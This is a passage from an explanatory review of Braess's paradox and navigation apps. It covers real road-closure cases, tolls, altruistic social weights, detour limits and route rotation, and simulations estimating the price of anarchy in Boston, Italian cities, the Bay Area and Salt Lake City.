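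The second case is the only one in which live information turns an improvement into a loss. The new road should have shortened trips by about 3 percent. But the live estimates ignored queues at the junctions and were wrong by up to almost 30 percent. Since all the drivers saw the same estimates, too many of them kept switching routes at once. Drivers who relied on memory had different experiences and reacted more slowly, and they still benefited from the new road. Like the price of GPS, this result applies best to apps that rely heavily on a snapshot of current traffic.

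Real traffic includes both kinds of driver. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, repeated the 248-car case with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of drivers using the app-like information. The new road made trips slower at every mix, but the mix affected how stable the traffic was. When everyone relied on memory, the great majority of drivers kept to the same route from one trip to the next, while with the app about half switched each time.

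Other kinds of information might prevent the problem. Bittihn and Schadschneider cite earlier models in which drivers given a special form of information about their own past trips avoided the bad equilibrium.

Live information can both help and harm drivers even without a Braess network. Toso and colleagues modeled two parallel roads, a short one that can carry 900 vehicles an hour and a longer one that can carry 1,800. Without the app, a third of drivers choose the short road. If demand is 1,500 vehicles an hour and app users always take the faster road, the average trip is shortest when 27.5 percent of drivers use the app. By the paper's formulas, it falls from about 7.0 minutes with no app users to 6.3. Full adoption makes the average trip less than a second longer than this minimum, so the app is almost entirely beneficial in this case.

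At 2,100 vehicles an hour, the short road is full once about 15 percent of drivers use the app. The app still ranks it as faster than the long road, so the model produces the growing entrance queue described earlier. Simulations of individual cars also showed the short road filling up and traffic backing up behind it. Better knowledge of the long road's spare capacity would not help as long as the app ranks the roads by driving time alone.

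### Who bears the loss

In Braess's example, everyone starts from the same place and loses the same 15 minutes. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) studied a version with two starting points, representing two neighborhoods, and one destination. They report that adding a free link raises the total travel time of 200 commuters at equilibrium from 300 to 400 and affects both neighborhoods equally. The size of that increase is doubtful, because the travel-time functions printed in the paper give an equilibrium total of 400 even without the link.

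Their main result comes from simulated commuters who learn by trial and error. Each one estimates how long every route takes, updates the estimates after each trip and gradually settles on the best route. The learning rate sets how much a new trip changes the estimate. When both neighborhoods learned at the same rate, neither had a lasting advantage. When one learned up to five times as fast as the other, its commuters had shorter trips after the link opened and kept this advantage to the end of the 10,000 rounds. The total time lost was about the same in both cases, so a planner who looked only at the total would have missed the inequality.

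Michailidis and colleagues treat the learning rate as a stand-in for money, spare time and access to information. None of their simulated commuters has a navigation app, but an app speeds up learning about new routes. A similar gap could therefore arise if people in one neighborhood use apps more than people in another.

### Stuttgart, 42nd Street and Cheonggyecheon

Writers on the paradox often cite three road closures as real examples. A closure shows a Braess effect only if it speeds up the same trips that people were making before. Traffic can also improve because demand falls as some people stop driving, which Braess's example excludes by keeping the number of drivers fixed. Faster traffic after a closure is therefore not enough to establish a Braess effect.

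The oldest case is from Stuttgart in the late 1960s. The city had invested in its clogged road network, but traffic did not improve until the authorities closed a section of the new roads. Szpiro presents this as the event that motivated Braess's research, which is uncertain because Braess published in 1968 and the usual source for the story is a book from 1969. The order of events fits a Braess effect better than in the other two cases, because the improvement came from closing a newly opened road. However, the story as usually told is only anecdotal, since it includes no traffic counts or travel times.

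New York City closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in April 1990. People expected severe congestion, but Alvarez (2015), in *Want less traffic?*, cites a December 1990 New York Times report that traffic flow improved. This is weak evidence for a Braess effect. Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, and drivers who expected congestion had good reason to stay away. A single day is also too short for traffic to settle into a new equilibrium. Tittel's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* uses the same closure as an illustration but describes the paradox as rarely witnessed in street networks.

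Seoul is the best-documented case. In 2003, the city began demolishing the expressway over the Cheonggyecheon stream, and the center did not gridlock as many had feared. Streetsblog NYC's *Seoul's New Heart* (2006) traces the idea to 1999, when the city had to shut one of three tunnels. Hwang, a planner on the project, recalled that car volumes then dropped, and called this a case of Braess's paradox. But a drop in car volumes is a sign of reduced demand, whereas in Braess's example the number of cars stays at 4,000.

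Other evidence from Seoul is consistent with this. Seoul Solution's *Removal of Overpasses in Seoul to Improve the Cityscape & Transportation Environment* reports that congestion near the stream is not severe, that more and more cars no longer enter the center, and that policy has shifted toward public transit. Chung, Hwang and Bae (2012) studied the removal in *The loss of road capacity and self-compliance*, tracking changes in how people travelled as well as traffic volumes and speeds. Some drivers may also have found better routes once the expressway was gone, but with so many other changes at the same time, it would be very hard to tell how much that contributed.

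Planners call the drop in car trips after a road closure "traffic evaporation." Viewpoint Vancouver's *Paris, Road Closures, Traffic Evaporation and the Braess Paradox* (2017) quotes Paul Lecroart, an urban planner for the Paris region, who found it in every city he studied where authorities had removed urban expressways. Evaporation is a good reason to worry less about closing roads, but it is a different mechanism from Braess's, although the article's title mentions both.

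Some lists of observed cases include cities where the effect was only modeled. Michailidis and colleagues, for example, name Boston alongside New York and Seoul, but nobody tested the Boston finding by closing roads. Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* describes it as a calculation by Michael Gastner's team that six possible road closures would reduce delays if drivers choose their routes selfishly.

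*We should be testing street removal* (jefftk, 2012) quotes a 1990 text's claim that a new street in a congested network probably makes things worse at least half the time. This figure has a similar problem, since it comes from a 1983 mathematical paper rather than from observations of real streets. In response to the claim, jefftk asks why cities don't test rush-hour closures, using simulations to pick the most promising streets. To detect a Braess effect, a city would have to count trips as well as measure speeds, and keep each street closed long enough for drivers to settle into new routes. If the same number of people then made the same trips in less time, and slowed down again when the street reopened, reduced demand could not explain the faster trips.

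## Tolls, altruistic weights and detour limits: the theory of making routes account for others

Closing a road keeps everyone off it, even though some use of it may be worthwhile. In the Braess example with 4,000 drivers, the system optimum still has 500 of them on the link. A more precise remedy leaves the roads open and makes each route choice reflect the delay it causes others.

An ordinary navigation app ignores the delay that its user's car causes others, which is x × t′(x) on a road with x vehicles and travel time t(x). A city can bring it in by charging a toll of the same value, which economists call a *marginal-cost toll*. Alternatively, the app's designers can give the app a *social weight*, α, and have it choose the route with the smallest total of

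t(x) + α × x × t′(x)

At α = 0 this is an ordinary app, and at α = 1 it gives other people's delay the same weight as its user's time.

In theory, both methods can make the equilibrium the same as the system optimum. Boyles and colleagues showed that this happens if everyone uses a weight of 1. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) notes that it also happens if everyone pays the toll and puts the same money value on an hour. With the toll, the app can remain *user-aligned*, meaning designed to advance only its own user's goals, but it has to count money as well as minutes.

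### A toll on Pigou's roads

On Pigou's roads, a toll worth half an hour raises the cost of the second road from x to x + 1/2 hours, where x is its share of the drivers. Both roads then cost one hour when half the drivers use each, which is the optimal split.

The toll alone makes no driver better off. Those on the first road still take 60 minutes, and those on the second spend 30 minutes plus a toll worth another 30. The revenue equals the value of all the time saved, an average of 15 minutes per driver, so the toll does some good only if the city doesn't waste the money. If the city returns it in equal shares, each driver's time and toll, less the refund, add up to the equivalent of 45 minutes.

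The toll also has to be in money, and people value time differently. A $10 toll is equivalent to half an hour for drivers who value an hour at $20, but only 15 minutes for those who value it at $40. If all drivers valued an hour at $40, three quarters of them would still take the second road.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) adds that road pricing helps mostly by reducing the number of trips rather than by improving routes. Actual schemes are also cruder than the theory. New York's congestion charge, for example, is a fee for entering a zone and does not vary with the delay on each road.

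A social weight involves no money, but someone still has to estimate the delay each car causes others. With a travel-time function, this takes one line of algebra. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) estimates the delay without a formula, by rerunning a traffic simulation with one car removed and measuring how much sooner the others arrive.

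### Small diversions are cheap

With a social weight of α, drivers count the second road as x + αx hours, so the share who take it settles at 1/(1 + α). The remaining share, β, takes the slow road. For β up to one half, the average trip takes (1 − β)² + β hours.

| Drivers on the slow road (β) | Social weight that produces this | Time on the second road | Average time, all drivers | Share of the possible saving | Time a diverted driver could save by defecting |
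|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 min | 60 min | 0% | 0 min |
| 10% | 0.11 | 54 min | 54.6 min | 36% | 6 min |
| 20% | 0.25 | 48 min | 50.4 min | 64% | 12 min |
| 30% | 0.43 | 42 min | 47.4 min | 84% | 18 min |
| 40% | 0.67 | 36 min | 45.6 min | 96% | 24 min |
| 50% | 1 | 30 min | 45 min | 100% | 30 min |

Diverting a tenth of the drivers cuts the average trip from 1 hour to 0.91, which is more than a third of the possible saving. The diverted drivers still take an hour, as they did at the old equilibrium, but they give up a gain that everyone else receives, and this gain grows with β.

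All the routes in use at equilibrium take equally long, so moving the first few drivers to another one adds almost no time to their trips, while everybody left on the crowded road speeds up. Later diversions help fewer people and delay the diverted driver more. Going from 40 to 50 percent adds only 4 percent of the possible saving, yet it raises the time a driver can save by defecting from 24 minutes to 30. This is a good argument for modest schemes, such as the one Google has tested.

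The last column also gives the toll that would produce each split. A toll removes the gain from defecting, but a social weight leaves it in place, and any driver can get it by opening a rival app. The theory gives the size of this gain, but finding out whether drivers comply anyway requires experiments.

### How much weight is enough

On larger networks, even a partial weight limits the excess travel time. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, proved that if every driver has a weight of at least α, the price of anarchy is at most 1/α on any network. A weight of one half therefore keeps total travel time within twice the optimum, however steeply travel times rise with traffic, while with no weight it can exceed the optimum by any factor.

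When all drivers have the same weight α, the bound has a short proof. Let T be the total travel time, and let B be what the total would be if drivers joined each road one at a time and each was slowed only by those already on it. B is never more than T, because in reality later cars slow the earlier ones too. One more driver on a road raises B by t(x) and T by t(x) + x × t′(x), so it raises the mixture (1 − α)B + αT by t(x) + α × x × t′(x). Drivers with weight α compare routes by this same cost, so under mild conditions their equilibrium minimizes the mixture. The mixture is at least αT at the equilibrium and at most T*, the optimal total, at the optimum, so αT at the equilibrium is at most T*.

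For straight-line travel times, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give a much better bound:

price of anarchy ≤ 4 / (3 + 2α − α²)

The earlier proof of the 4/3 theorem also gives this result if the frozen cost of each road includes the weighted delay to others. The quarter in the last step then shrinks to (1 − α)²/4, so a weight of one half reduces the worst possible loss from 33 percent to about 7 percent.

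These results are for large populations. With only a few drivers, altruism can make the worst case worse. For travel times that rise linearly with traffic, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism*, found a bound that works out at (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), where α is the weight each driver puts on everyone's total travel time. The bound rises from 5/2 for selfish drivers to 3 for complete altruists.

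The example with four drivers and three towns shows how altruists can get stuck. All four travel through the third town, which takes 10 minutes in total, while direct trips would take 4. Yet a driver who cares only about the total has no reason to switch to the direct road alone. If the driver starts at U, switching raises the total to 11, because two other cars are already on that road. If the driver starts at V or W, the total stays at 10.

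Chen and colleagues explain the general pattern in a similar way. Because altruists care about harm to others, they reject some changes that would help themselves, so more arrangements are stable, including some bad ones. But the best stable arrangement tends to improve, which would matter if an app could choose which one traffic settles into.

### When half the drivers are altruists

A mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers can do worse than selfish drivers alone, even in a large population. Brown proves this using an example with three parallel roads. Half the drivers use a weight of 1 and know only roads 1 and 2, perhaps because their app's map lacks the third. The other half are selfish and know all three.

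| Road | Minutes when a share x of all drivers use it | If everyone is selfish | If half are altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | empty | all the altruists |
| 2 | 120x | 50% of drivers | all the selfish drivers |
| 3 | 60 | 50% of drivers | empty |
| Average trip | | 60 min | 90 min |

If everyone is selfish, the drivers who know only roads 1 and 2 use road 2, the others use road 3, and every trip takes 60 minutes. If the first group become altruists, each calculates that using road 2 takes 60 minutes of their own time and adds a total of 60 minutes to other drivers' trips. The sum equals the 120 minutes on road 1, so they are willing to move there. As they leave, selfish drivers switch from road 3 and fill road 2 again. The altruists' trips now take 120 minutes, while everyone else's still take 60.

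The choices in this example are ties, but small changes in travel times break them. If road 1 takes 119 minutes and road 3 takes 61, both groups strictly prefer the bad arrangement.

The altruists misjudge their effect on others because x × t′(x) measures the delay to other drivers if those drivers stay on their current roads. Here, other drivers replace anyone who leaves road 2, so leaving it doesn't reduce anyone's delay.

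Brown proves that, on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, altruism can do the most harm when exactly half the drivers are altruists. If travel times are polynomials of degree d, total travel time can then be 1 + d/2 times what it would be if everyone were selfish. This ratio is 1.5 for linear travel times and 3 for degree 4, compared with prices of anarchy of 1.33 and 2.15. The possible harm shrinks to zero as the altruists' share approaches zero or one. Selfish drivers as a group never lose on these networks, so the altruists bear the entire loss.

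If the roads run side by side and everyone can use all of them, altruists never make traffic worse. Brown cites earlier work showing this, and showing that altruists can do harm in more complicated networks even when everyone has the same choices. Tolls carry the same risk if some drivers ignore them. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) studies the effect beyond roads, in general situations where people choose between two options.

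Nothing here shows how often altruism backfires in real traffic. But a company whose app guides half the cars in a city can't assume that a full social weight will help, and a mistake would harm its own users.

### Steering part of the traffic

A planner who controls only some of the cars can avoid the altruists' mistake by predicting how the other drivers will react. Researchers call this *Stackelberg routing*, after an economic model in which a leader moves first and followers respond. On Pigou's roads, the planner sends the controlled cars to the slow road and everyone else takes the fast one. The earlier table shows the best result for each share of traffic the planner controls, and controlling half is enough to reach the optimum.

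Controlling half of the drivers may achieve nothing in heavier traffic. With twice as many drivers on the same two roads, half of them take each road at equilibrium, and every trip takes an hour. If the planner steers up to half of all drivers onto the slow road, enough of the others still take the second road that it also takes an hour. Trips get shorter only when the planner steers more than half, and the planner must control three quarters of the drivers to reach the optimum.

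On more complicated networks, the guarantees can disappear. Brown cites a proof that if any fixed share of drivers remains selfish, some networks and travel-time functions make the result arbitrarily bad, no matter how well the planner routes the others.

Li, Saad and Lokhov (2020), in *Reducing Urban Traffic Congestion Due To Localized Routing Decisions*, got more encouraging results from simulations of Birmingham, England, and an artificial network. Some drivers chose a road at each junction by looking one road ahead, while the rest followed centrally optimized advice. At the best share of guided drivers, the measure of how early people arrived improved by 7 to 14 percent. The unguided drivers were shortsighted as well as selfish, so some of this gain probably came from better information rather than from consideration for others. In one test, the result was slightly worse when nearly everyone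 followed the advice. Li and colleagues attribute this to their optimization method, which had more trouble finding good solutions without the unguided drivers' choices to build on.

### A cap on the detour

An app could also minimize total travel time without sending any one driver on too long a detour. Jahn, Möhring, Schulz and Stier-Moses developed this idea in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (2005). Their method excludes routes that are too long by some chosen standard and minimizes total travel time using the rest. A *detour limit* of 1.25, for example, allows a recommended route to take at most 25 percent longer than the driver's fastest one.

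On Pigou's roads, a limit of 1.25 lets the app use the slow road as long as the other road takes at least 48 minutes. The app can therefore divert 20 percent of drivers and achieve 64 percent of the possible time saving. In this example, a limit of 1 + α has the same effect as a social weight of α. A practical advantage of the limit is that it caps each user's sacrifice, while under a social weight the sacrifice depends on how many others would benefit.

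The promise depends on what a driver's trip is compared with. *Reconciling Selfish Routing with Social Good* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes fairness relative to the old equilibrium from fairness relative to other drivers. At Pigou's optimum, the slow road takes as long as every trip did at the old equilibrium, so it is not a detour by the first standard, but it takes twice as long as the other road.

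Different ways of assigning drivers to routes can also produce the same traffic on each road. Suppose each trip crosses two copies of Pigou's network in a row. At the optimum, half of the drivers use each road in each copy. An app could give half of them the fast road twice, for a trip of 1 hour, and the other half the slow road twice, for 2 hours. Or it could give everyone one fast and one slow road, so that all trips take 1.5 hours. Total travel time is the same either way, but the second assignment gives no driver a reason to envy another.

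Drivers would still be tempted to defect, since one who took both fast roads would need only an hour. The assignment therefore passes a test that compares only the routes people use, but it exceeds a detour limit of 1.25 times the travel time of the fastest available route. Basu and colleagues also show that the users of an envy-free assignment can all be on equally terrible routes.

Basu and colleagues proved that finding the best assignment within a limit is NP-hard for some limits. This means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Approximate methods may still be good enough for a city.

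### Taking turns

Commuters make the same trip many times, so an app can rotate who takes the slow road. On Pigou's roads, two groups could alternate between 60-minute and 30-minute trips. Everyone would average 45 minutes, and traffic would be at the system optimum every day.

Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, generalize this idea. In their first example, three drivers each take 5 minutes at equilibrium. At the optimum, two take 3 minutes and the third takes 6. If each driver takes the slow route every third day, they all average 4 minutes instead of 5.

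A fair rotation always exists for people making the same trip. Each day, every driver on a list takes the route that the driver above them had the day before, and the first driver takes the last driver's route. After as many days as there are drivers, each driver has used each route as often as every other driver. With hundreds of drivers this takes too long, but there are shortcuts. In another example, 18 drivers have routes of 15 minutes (4 drivers), 14 minutes (6) and 9 minutes (8), an average of 12 minutes. Moving the assignments two places a day finishes the rotation in 9 days instead of 18. Splitting the drivers into two groups is faster still. Eight drivers can alternate between the 15-minute and 9-minute routes and finish in two days, while the other ten rotate among the remaining places in five days.

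In a model of Barcelona, the optimum saved 2 to 3 percent of total travel time. Half of the rotations took 11 days or less, but 5 percent took more than 90, and the longest took 777. A simpler rule gives each day's fastest routes to the drivers who have lost the most so far. It doesn't always equalize times exactly, but after ten days it had removed about 93 percent of the initial inequality by the paper's measure.

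Rotating routes among travelers can't help everyone. For 17.5 percent of Barcelona's origin-destination pairs, the average trip was longer at the optimum than at equilibrium, so people who make those trips would still be worse off on average if they took turns. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest ruling out such cases in the optimization but leave the difficult computation to later work.

Drivers can also still cheat on their slow days. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that compliance could reach 100 percent without penalties because everyone gains compared with the old equilibrium, but this doesn't follow, since a driver who skips the slow days gains even more. They mention expulsion from the scheme as a possible penalty, but on Pigou's roads an expelled driver could take the fast road every day and average 30 minutes instead of 45. Expulsion would deter people only if they needed the scheme to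 find or use the fast route.

### Recommendations that drivers learn to trust or distrust

Calculating routes that account for others need not be the main obstacle. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment*, trained a program to assign routes to travelers one by one, penalizing it for each traveler's own time plus the delay to others. On Braess's original network with six cars, it learned to leave the harmful link empty, which brought every trip back from 92 minutes to 83. On a network with 1,700 travelers, it came within 0.35 percent of the optimum, though every traveler in both tests followed the assigned route.

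Carissimo and colleagues cite a theorem that in a large population of rational, fully informed drivers, private recommendations cannot improve on an ordinary equilibrium. On Pigou's roads, such drivers would ignore any advice to take the slow road. Without tolls or penalties, recommendations can therefore work only on drivers who are willing to make a sacrifice or who don't know exactly what they would gain by ignoring the advice.

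Carissimo and colleagues studied drivers of the second sort. Their simulated drivers travel through a Braess network repeatedly and learn by trial and error which route works best after each signal from a recommender. The signals don't have to name a route and could just be colors. The recommender has access to what every driver has learned and picks signals that keep the drivers underestimating the shortcut. It has to keep varying the signals, because a constant signal has the same effect as none.

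The average trip takes 2 units of time at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum. With 93 possible signals, the recommender brought traffic very close to the optimum. With only three, it did about as well as no recommender, and random signals gave worse results than none. No real app knows its users so completely. Carissimo and colleagues also warn that the same technique could steer people toward other goals, which raises the question of whether an app may steer its users this way.

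*Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (Brown, Nadendla and Das, 2025) models trust directly. A driver with trust of 0.25 gives 25 percent weight to the app's travel-time estimate and 75 percent to their own belief. If the driver rejects a route, the app can offer another, up to three in all. Trust then changes with the results, and the app tries to infer it from the driver's choices. In simulations, the app's error fell toward zero after about forty trips.

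The benefits are harder to judge, because the simulation guides only one driver. In a test with two Manhattan roads and trust of 0.5, guidance reduced total congestion by less than 0.001 percent and shortened the driver's own trip by about 3 percent, compared with the driver choosing alone. Complete obedience would have shortened the trip by about 16 percent, because the app had data on the true state of traffic and the driver did not. In this test, advice that was good for the city was usually good for the driver too. Trust is harder to sustain on Pigou's slow road, where the driver can see afterwards that following the advice added half an hour to the trip.

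## Estimates and simulations on real road networks

Theory gives an upper limit on how much time better routes could save, but estimating the savings for a particular city requires a map, a record of where people travel and a travel-time function for each road. Part of the estimate must always be calculated, because nobody has ever observed a city at its system optimum.

### How far cities are from the optimum

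*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) gave an early estimate, using the principal roads of Boston, London and New York from Google Maps. It assumed that all the traffic in each city made the same trip, such as Harvard Square to Boston Common. It modelled delays with a version of the Bureau of Public Roads function that has a tenth power in place of the fourth, so delays rise very steeply near capacity. As the number of cars varied, the price of anarchy peaked at about 1.30 in Boston, 1.28 in New York and 1.24 in London.

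At Boston's peak ratio of 1.30, optimal routing would save 23 percent of drivers' travel time (0.30/1.30), not the 30 percent that Youn and colleagues describe as wasted. That peak occurs at only one level of traffic, about 10,000 vehicles an hour. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) notes that all three cities had a ratio of 1 in light and heavy traffic, as theory predicts, and that the ratio rose and fell in between.

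The six Boston road closures that would speed up selfish drivers come from the same model, which also produced seven such closures for London and twelve for New York. A different start and destination could give a different list.

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts, recorded for every minute of 2012, to infer how many vehicles were on each highway. They assumed that this traffic was at user equilibrium, estimated the travel-time function and the set of trips that would best explain it, and used these to calculate the optimum. On the evenings of April 2012, total travel time averaged about 1.5 times the optimum on each of three highway networks, so optimal routing would reduce it by about a third.

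This is probably too high. On one network the ratio was above 2.2 on some days, but on a larger network that contained it, the ratio was not unusually high on those days. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger network's many extra routes, but errors in the estimates could produce the same pattern. The calculation also compares traffic inferred from speeds with an optimum for estimated trips. If the estimate misses some trips, the optimum looks better than it is. Zhang and colleagues warn that all their numbers are only estimates because of inaccuracies in the data and models.

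Monnot and colleagues' range of 1.11 to 1.22 for Singapore needs care for a different reason. Instead of calculating a system optimum, they compared the recorded duration of students' morning trips with the best trip that Google Directions offered. The lower figure uses Google's times for heavy traffic. If every student had already been on the fastest route, as at user equilibrium, this figure would have been 1 however much time selfish routing wasted. The higher figure uses times for light traffic. Rerouting rush-hour cars is unlikely to beat those times, so this figure serves as an upper limit. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) therefore concludes that Singapore's true price of anarchy is lower than the estimate.

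The range also pools car trips, for which the ratio was 1.40 to 1.94, with public transport, for which it was about 1. The students were not quite at equilibrium either. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighborhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same means of transport. After they excluded the fastest student in each group and some extreme cases, the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest in the same group. Yet about 94 percent of the students who always used the same mode also kept the same route.

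Çolak, Lima and González (2016) make the broadest comparison, in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*. They used billions of mobile phone records to work out where people lived and worked in five metropolitan areas, and estimated morning rush-hour trips from this. They then calculated the user equilibrium and the system optimum. The times below are their averages per trip, and the ratios are calculated from them.

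| City | Empty roads | User equilibrium | System optimum | Ratio of equilibrium to optimum | Share of congestion delay due to selfish routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 min | 34.7 min | 32.1 min | 1.08 | 18% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 min | 33.6 min | 31.0 min | 1.08 | 21% |
| Boston | 19.3 min | 27.5 min | 26.2 min | 1.05 | 16% |
| Lisbon | 22.4 min | 30.4 min | 28.3 min | 1.07 | 27% |
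| Porto | 15.3 min | 19.3 min | 18.2 min | 1.06 | 28% |

By these estimates, perfect coordination would save the average commuter between one and three minutes. Most of the delay would remain, because there are too many cars for the roads at that hour.

The three estimates for Boston are 1.05, 1.30 and about 1.5. The 1.30 is the worst case for a single trip with a very steep travel-time function, and the 1.5 covers only highways. The 1.05 is the best guide to what a whole city could save, because it averages over all of the region's estimated car commuters, many of whom meet little congestion. It depends on the assumption that drivers are at equilibrium. Çolak and colleagues' estimated travel times were longer overall than those of an online map provider, and they suggest this may be because real drivers are somewhere between equilibrium and optimum. Overestimating the traffic would also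 make the estimated times longer.

Çolak and colleagues also gave drivers a social weight. In all five cities, a small weight was enough to achieve a large part of the possible saving, as on Pigou's roads. This effect was strongest in Rio and the Bay Area, the two most congested. More drivers gained than lost. The average savings were small, but the effect varied widely between drivers, and tens of thousands of vehicles saved ten minutes.

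All of these estimates use data from 2016 or earlier. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) includes a newer case study of how the ratio changes with the level of a road toll, using a simplified network of Zurich with 14,178 trips. The result depends on how one compares losses to different groups of users. Total travel time counts everyone's minutes equally, and a city that weighs them differently might choose a different toll.

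### Rising adoption in Florence, Milan and Rome

Researchers simulate the same city at different adoption rates to find out how much navigation apps contribute to the loss. *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) does this for Florence, Milan and Rome. It is an updated version of the work that found that apps send vehicles down fewer roads.

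The researchers reconstructed the morning rush hour from GPS records of private cars. For each trip, they requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, the last under three settings. A traffic simulator then modeled each vehicle's movement through the network, including queues at traffic lights. The researchers raised the share of drivers using an app from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, picking the users at random and repeating each step ten times. They did this in light traffic and in traffic close to congestion.

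The simulated drivers without an app also look for the fastest route, but they misjudge travel times. The program multiplies the expected time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5. The range is wide, but the errors partly cancel over a long route, and upper limits of 3 and 7 gave consistent results.

Cornacchia and colleagues define route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses. It rose very slightly at first, by about 1 percent at most, and then fell well below its starting point. Emissions of carbon dioxide followed a less uniform pattern. These are the results in heavy traffic:

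| City | Route diversity at full adoption | Adoption rate with the lowest emissions | Emissions at high adoption, compared with no app users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% lower | 70–80% | Lower, but by less than at the best rate |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% lower | 60–70% for Mapbox and Bing, 100% for the others | 19–22% lower with Google and TomTom |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% lower | 20–70%, depending on the service | 9.1% higher with Bing, 4.6% with Mapbox, 2.2% with Google, 0.5% with TomTom's fastest routes |

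In light traffic, full adoption cut emissions by 2 to 5 percent in Florence and 7 to 11 percent in Milan. In Rome, three of the six services raised emissions slightly even in light traffic.

Route diversity falls because similar requests get similar answers, and the best routes for many different trips share the same few fast roads. Using several apps doesn't help much. On average, about three quarters of their routes overlapped, and simulations that mixed the services gave similar results. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed the same pattern. A route that saves fuel for one car may no longer do so when everyone takes it.

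Cornacchia and colleagues showed on an artificial street grid that concentrating traffic does not necessarily cause harm by itself. With a single stream of traffic, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the vehicles used fewer streets. When a second stream crossed the first, the fastest routes for both met in the center of the grid, and emissions stopped falling.

This may explain the differences between the cities. In Milan, the apps moved traffic to several main roads that had been fairly empty. In Florence, they moved it to a main road with moderate traffic, which filled up when many drivers used the apps. In Rome, they added cars to a few roads that were already busy. Rome also offers drivers fewer alternatives than most cities. *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks* (Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) scored 56 cities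 on how many separate routes drivers can choose from without taking much longer than the fastest. Tokyo scored highest, at 8.7, and Rome scored 6.4. Many of the best routes in Rome use the ring road.

### Main roads or side streets?

In the Italian simulations, apps moved traffic toward highways and other major roads, which make up about 6 percent of the network. As adoption rose from 0 to 100 percent, these roads' share of emissions rose from 18 to 36 percent in Florence, 10 to 26 percent in Milan and 26 to 34 percent in Rome. This seems to conflict with the common complaint that apps fill residential streets.

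*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane, 2022) modeled a day of 19 million trips on a million road links in the San Francisco Bay Area, and found the problem that residents complain about. All simulated drivers start on the route that would be fastest on empty roads, and those without an app stay on it. An app can check for congestion about every five minutes, and it reroutes its user if that would save at least two minutes and 20 percent of the remaining time.

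When everyone used the app, traffic moved from major roads to smaller ones. About 7,000 kilometers of local streets carried more cars in the morning rush hour. Three quarters of that length gained fewer than six cars, but 110 kilometers became congested, mostly in cities such as San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose.

The two simulations make different assumptions about how people drive without an app. In the Bay Area simulation, they ignore congestion and crowd onto the highways, so the app spreads them out, whereas in the Italian one they scatter because they make random mistakes, and the app brings them together. The apps also use different traffic information. For the Italian simulation, Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not react to simulated jams. Live rerouting might send some of those cars back onto smaller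 streets. Cornacchia and colleagues instead expect a feedback loop between apps and traffic to make concentration worse, but their simulation does not include one.

### Why the simulations disagree about adoption

In the Bay Area simulation, total delay kept falling up to 100 percent adoption, though with diminishing returns after 70 percent. Even at full adoption, only about 2 percent of trips changed course, and these took 35 minutes on average instead of 51. Fuel use fell by just 0.4 percent.

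A much smaller simulation, of 130,000 vehicles in a district of Fremont, California, between 2 and 8 p.m., had a different result. Traffic did best when 30 to 60 percent of drivers rerouted along the way, and did badly when none did or when 90 or 100 percent did.

Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. In the Bay Area model, drivers without an app are so badly informed that nearly any live information helps. In Fremont, the drivers who do not reroute already follow routes from a calculated equilibrium, so the app has less room to improve them. Chan and colleagues also calculated a user equilibrium for the Bay Area, which had about half the delay that remained when every driver used the app. The app in their model reacts after a jam has formed, whereas drivers at equilibrium have already taken the jam into account.

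Google's simulation of Salt Lake City has a more realistic baseline but addresses a narrower question. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed a day in December 2020 from phone location records and traffic counters. It then randomly selected as many vehicles as had requested directions from Google Maps and gave each the fastest route in the simulated traffic at its departure. These vehicles saved 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Those whose routes changed saved 12.5 and 3.4 percent, so about half must have changed routes if the others saved nothing.

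These savings are averages over the rerouted vehicles only. Arora and colleagues don't report whether trips became faster or slower for the other cars, which kept their old routes. The result therefore shows that the app helped its users, but not how it affected traffic across the city. On Pigou's roads, for example, app users can still save time after adoption passes the level that is best for drivers as a whole.

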